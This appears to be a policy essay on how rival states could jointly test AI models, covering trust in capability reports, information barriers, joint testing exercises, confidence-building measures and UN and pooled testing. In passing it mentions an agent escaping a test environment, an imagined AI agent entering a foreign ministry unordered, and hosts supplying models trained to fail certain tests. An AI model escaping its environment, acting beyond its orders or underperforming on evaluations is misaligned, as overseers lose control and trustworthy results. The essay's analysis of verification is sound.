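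Rivals have little reason to believe a state that declares its models harmless. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Suppose also that the state that tested the model would always report the ability absent if it were, and would report it absent 90% of the time even if it were present, to hide an advantage. Such a report would raise the foreign government's estimate only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%. If the foreign government could take part in a test that would miss the ability only 20% of the time, a test that found no such ability would raise the estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%.

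Joint testing between states would be difficult. The host could supply a weaker version of the model, or one trained to fail on certain subjects. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, would prove that both sides had tested the same files, but not that the host had no better version elsewhere. The visitors would also learn about the host's best technology, and the host would learn from their questions what they feared.

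Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is real, and its owner doesn't want to reveal the design. One solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead and displays only a yes or no. Two states could in principle test an AI model the same way, by running secret questions on a sealed computer and seeing only whether the model passed. They would both have to trust the computer, though, and a state that could run the test repeatedly might work out the questions from the results.

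### Cooperation that exists and cooperation on paper

States already cooperate on testing, but most of the work is between friendly governments, and most plans for rivals are only plans.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes | Exists, with three public exercises in 2024 and 2025 | Languages, agents and some cyber tasks |
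| Joint American and British tests before release | Carried out on two models in 2024 | Biology, cyberattacks and software development |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Talks and warnings, no joint tests announced |
| UN scientific panel | Exists | Reviews research on non-military AI |
| Shared red-teaming and evaluation data as confidence-building measures | Proposed at a 2023 workshop | Any risk the participants choose |
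| Exchange of data between rivals | Proposed in *Lawfare* in 2026 | Results and experience from testing |
| Pooled testing for states without their own | Proposed by SIPRI | Depends on the members |

The international network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first exercise that November on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This matters for treaties or shared thresholds, because rival states that ran the same test on the same model and got different scores could suspect each other of cheating.

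The second exercise examined how models behave in different languages. The third, in 2025, tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and whether they could carry out cyber tasks. None of the three tested whether models would help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Sharing test questions about these weapons with ten governments would increase the chances of a leak, and each government has its own rules about who may see secrets.

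In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could do this partly because their countries have shared intelligence since the Second World War, so their experience is a poor guide to what other pairs of states could manage.

### Measures that rivals might accept

Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce suspicion between states without requiring them to give up weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop in 2023 to ask which measures would suit general-purpose AI. The participants named six, including crisis hotlines, incident reports, joint red-teaming, and shared datasets and evaluations.

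Some forms of cooperation between rival states are much easier than others. Two rivals could share a collection of requests that any model should refuse, since neither gains an advantage when the other's model refuses to help terrorists. Joint red-teaming of each other's best models would expose weaknesses that a spy would want to find. Testing an old or downloadable model together would avoid most of that problem. The testers would learn nothing about either side's newest systems, but they would find out whether they could agree on a method.

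The 2026 proposal in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and security, is for rival states to exchange data. Data about accidents is probably the best place to start. A state that explains how an agent escaped from a test environment helps its rival avoid the same accident, and both are safer if neither has to guess who was behind an incident such as an attack on a hospital. Sharing scores for dangerous abilities is riskier, because a high score could alarm the other side or encourage it to steal the model, and a low one could show that a state had fallen behind.

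The United States and China have taken limited steps toward cooperating on AI. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a new dialogue, and the US government also announced a channel for AI incidents.

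Such a channel would be valuable in a case like the one imagined earlier, in which an American AI agent enters a hostile country's ministry without anyone having ordered it. But a government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened. A hotline between capitals could not have carried a warning during those months unless the company had first told Washington. The voluntary practices that CAISI issued in October include notifying the government, which makes them more relevant to diplomacy than their title suggests.

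### The UN and states without testers

The UN's role is scientific and political for now. The General Assembly appointed the forty members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, although the United States voted against. The panel assesses published research and has no laboratory or right to inspect a model, so developers and governments control how much it can learn about dangerous abilities. When CAISI stops reporting on individual models, the panel loses a source of evidence.

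An inspectorate for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, would need much stronger powers. Its task would also be harder than the agency's, because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but someone can copy an AI model onto a few disks and leave the original in place.

Most states have no testing institute. If a model gives dangerous help in one of their languages, or if somebody uses it to deceive their voters, they learn about it from the developer, from a foreign government or after the harm is done. SIPRI has proposed that such states pool their testing. Ten countries paying $1 million a year each would match CAISI's budget, and they would have a better chance of persuading a large developer to grant early access than any of them would alone.

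States that pool their testing could start with downloadable models, which they can test without the developer's permission. Pooling would work best for tests that members can discuss openly, such as whether safeguards hold in Swahili or how well a model imitates local politicians. It would be a poor choice for weapons tests, because every member would receive the results and one careless member could leak them. Members would also have to decide who hosts the computers, who appoints the staff and whether a member may keep an embarrassing finding about its own companies out of the report.
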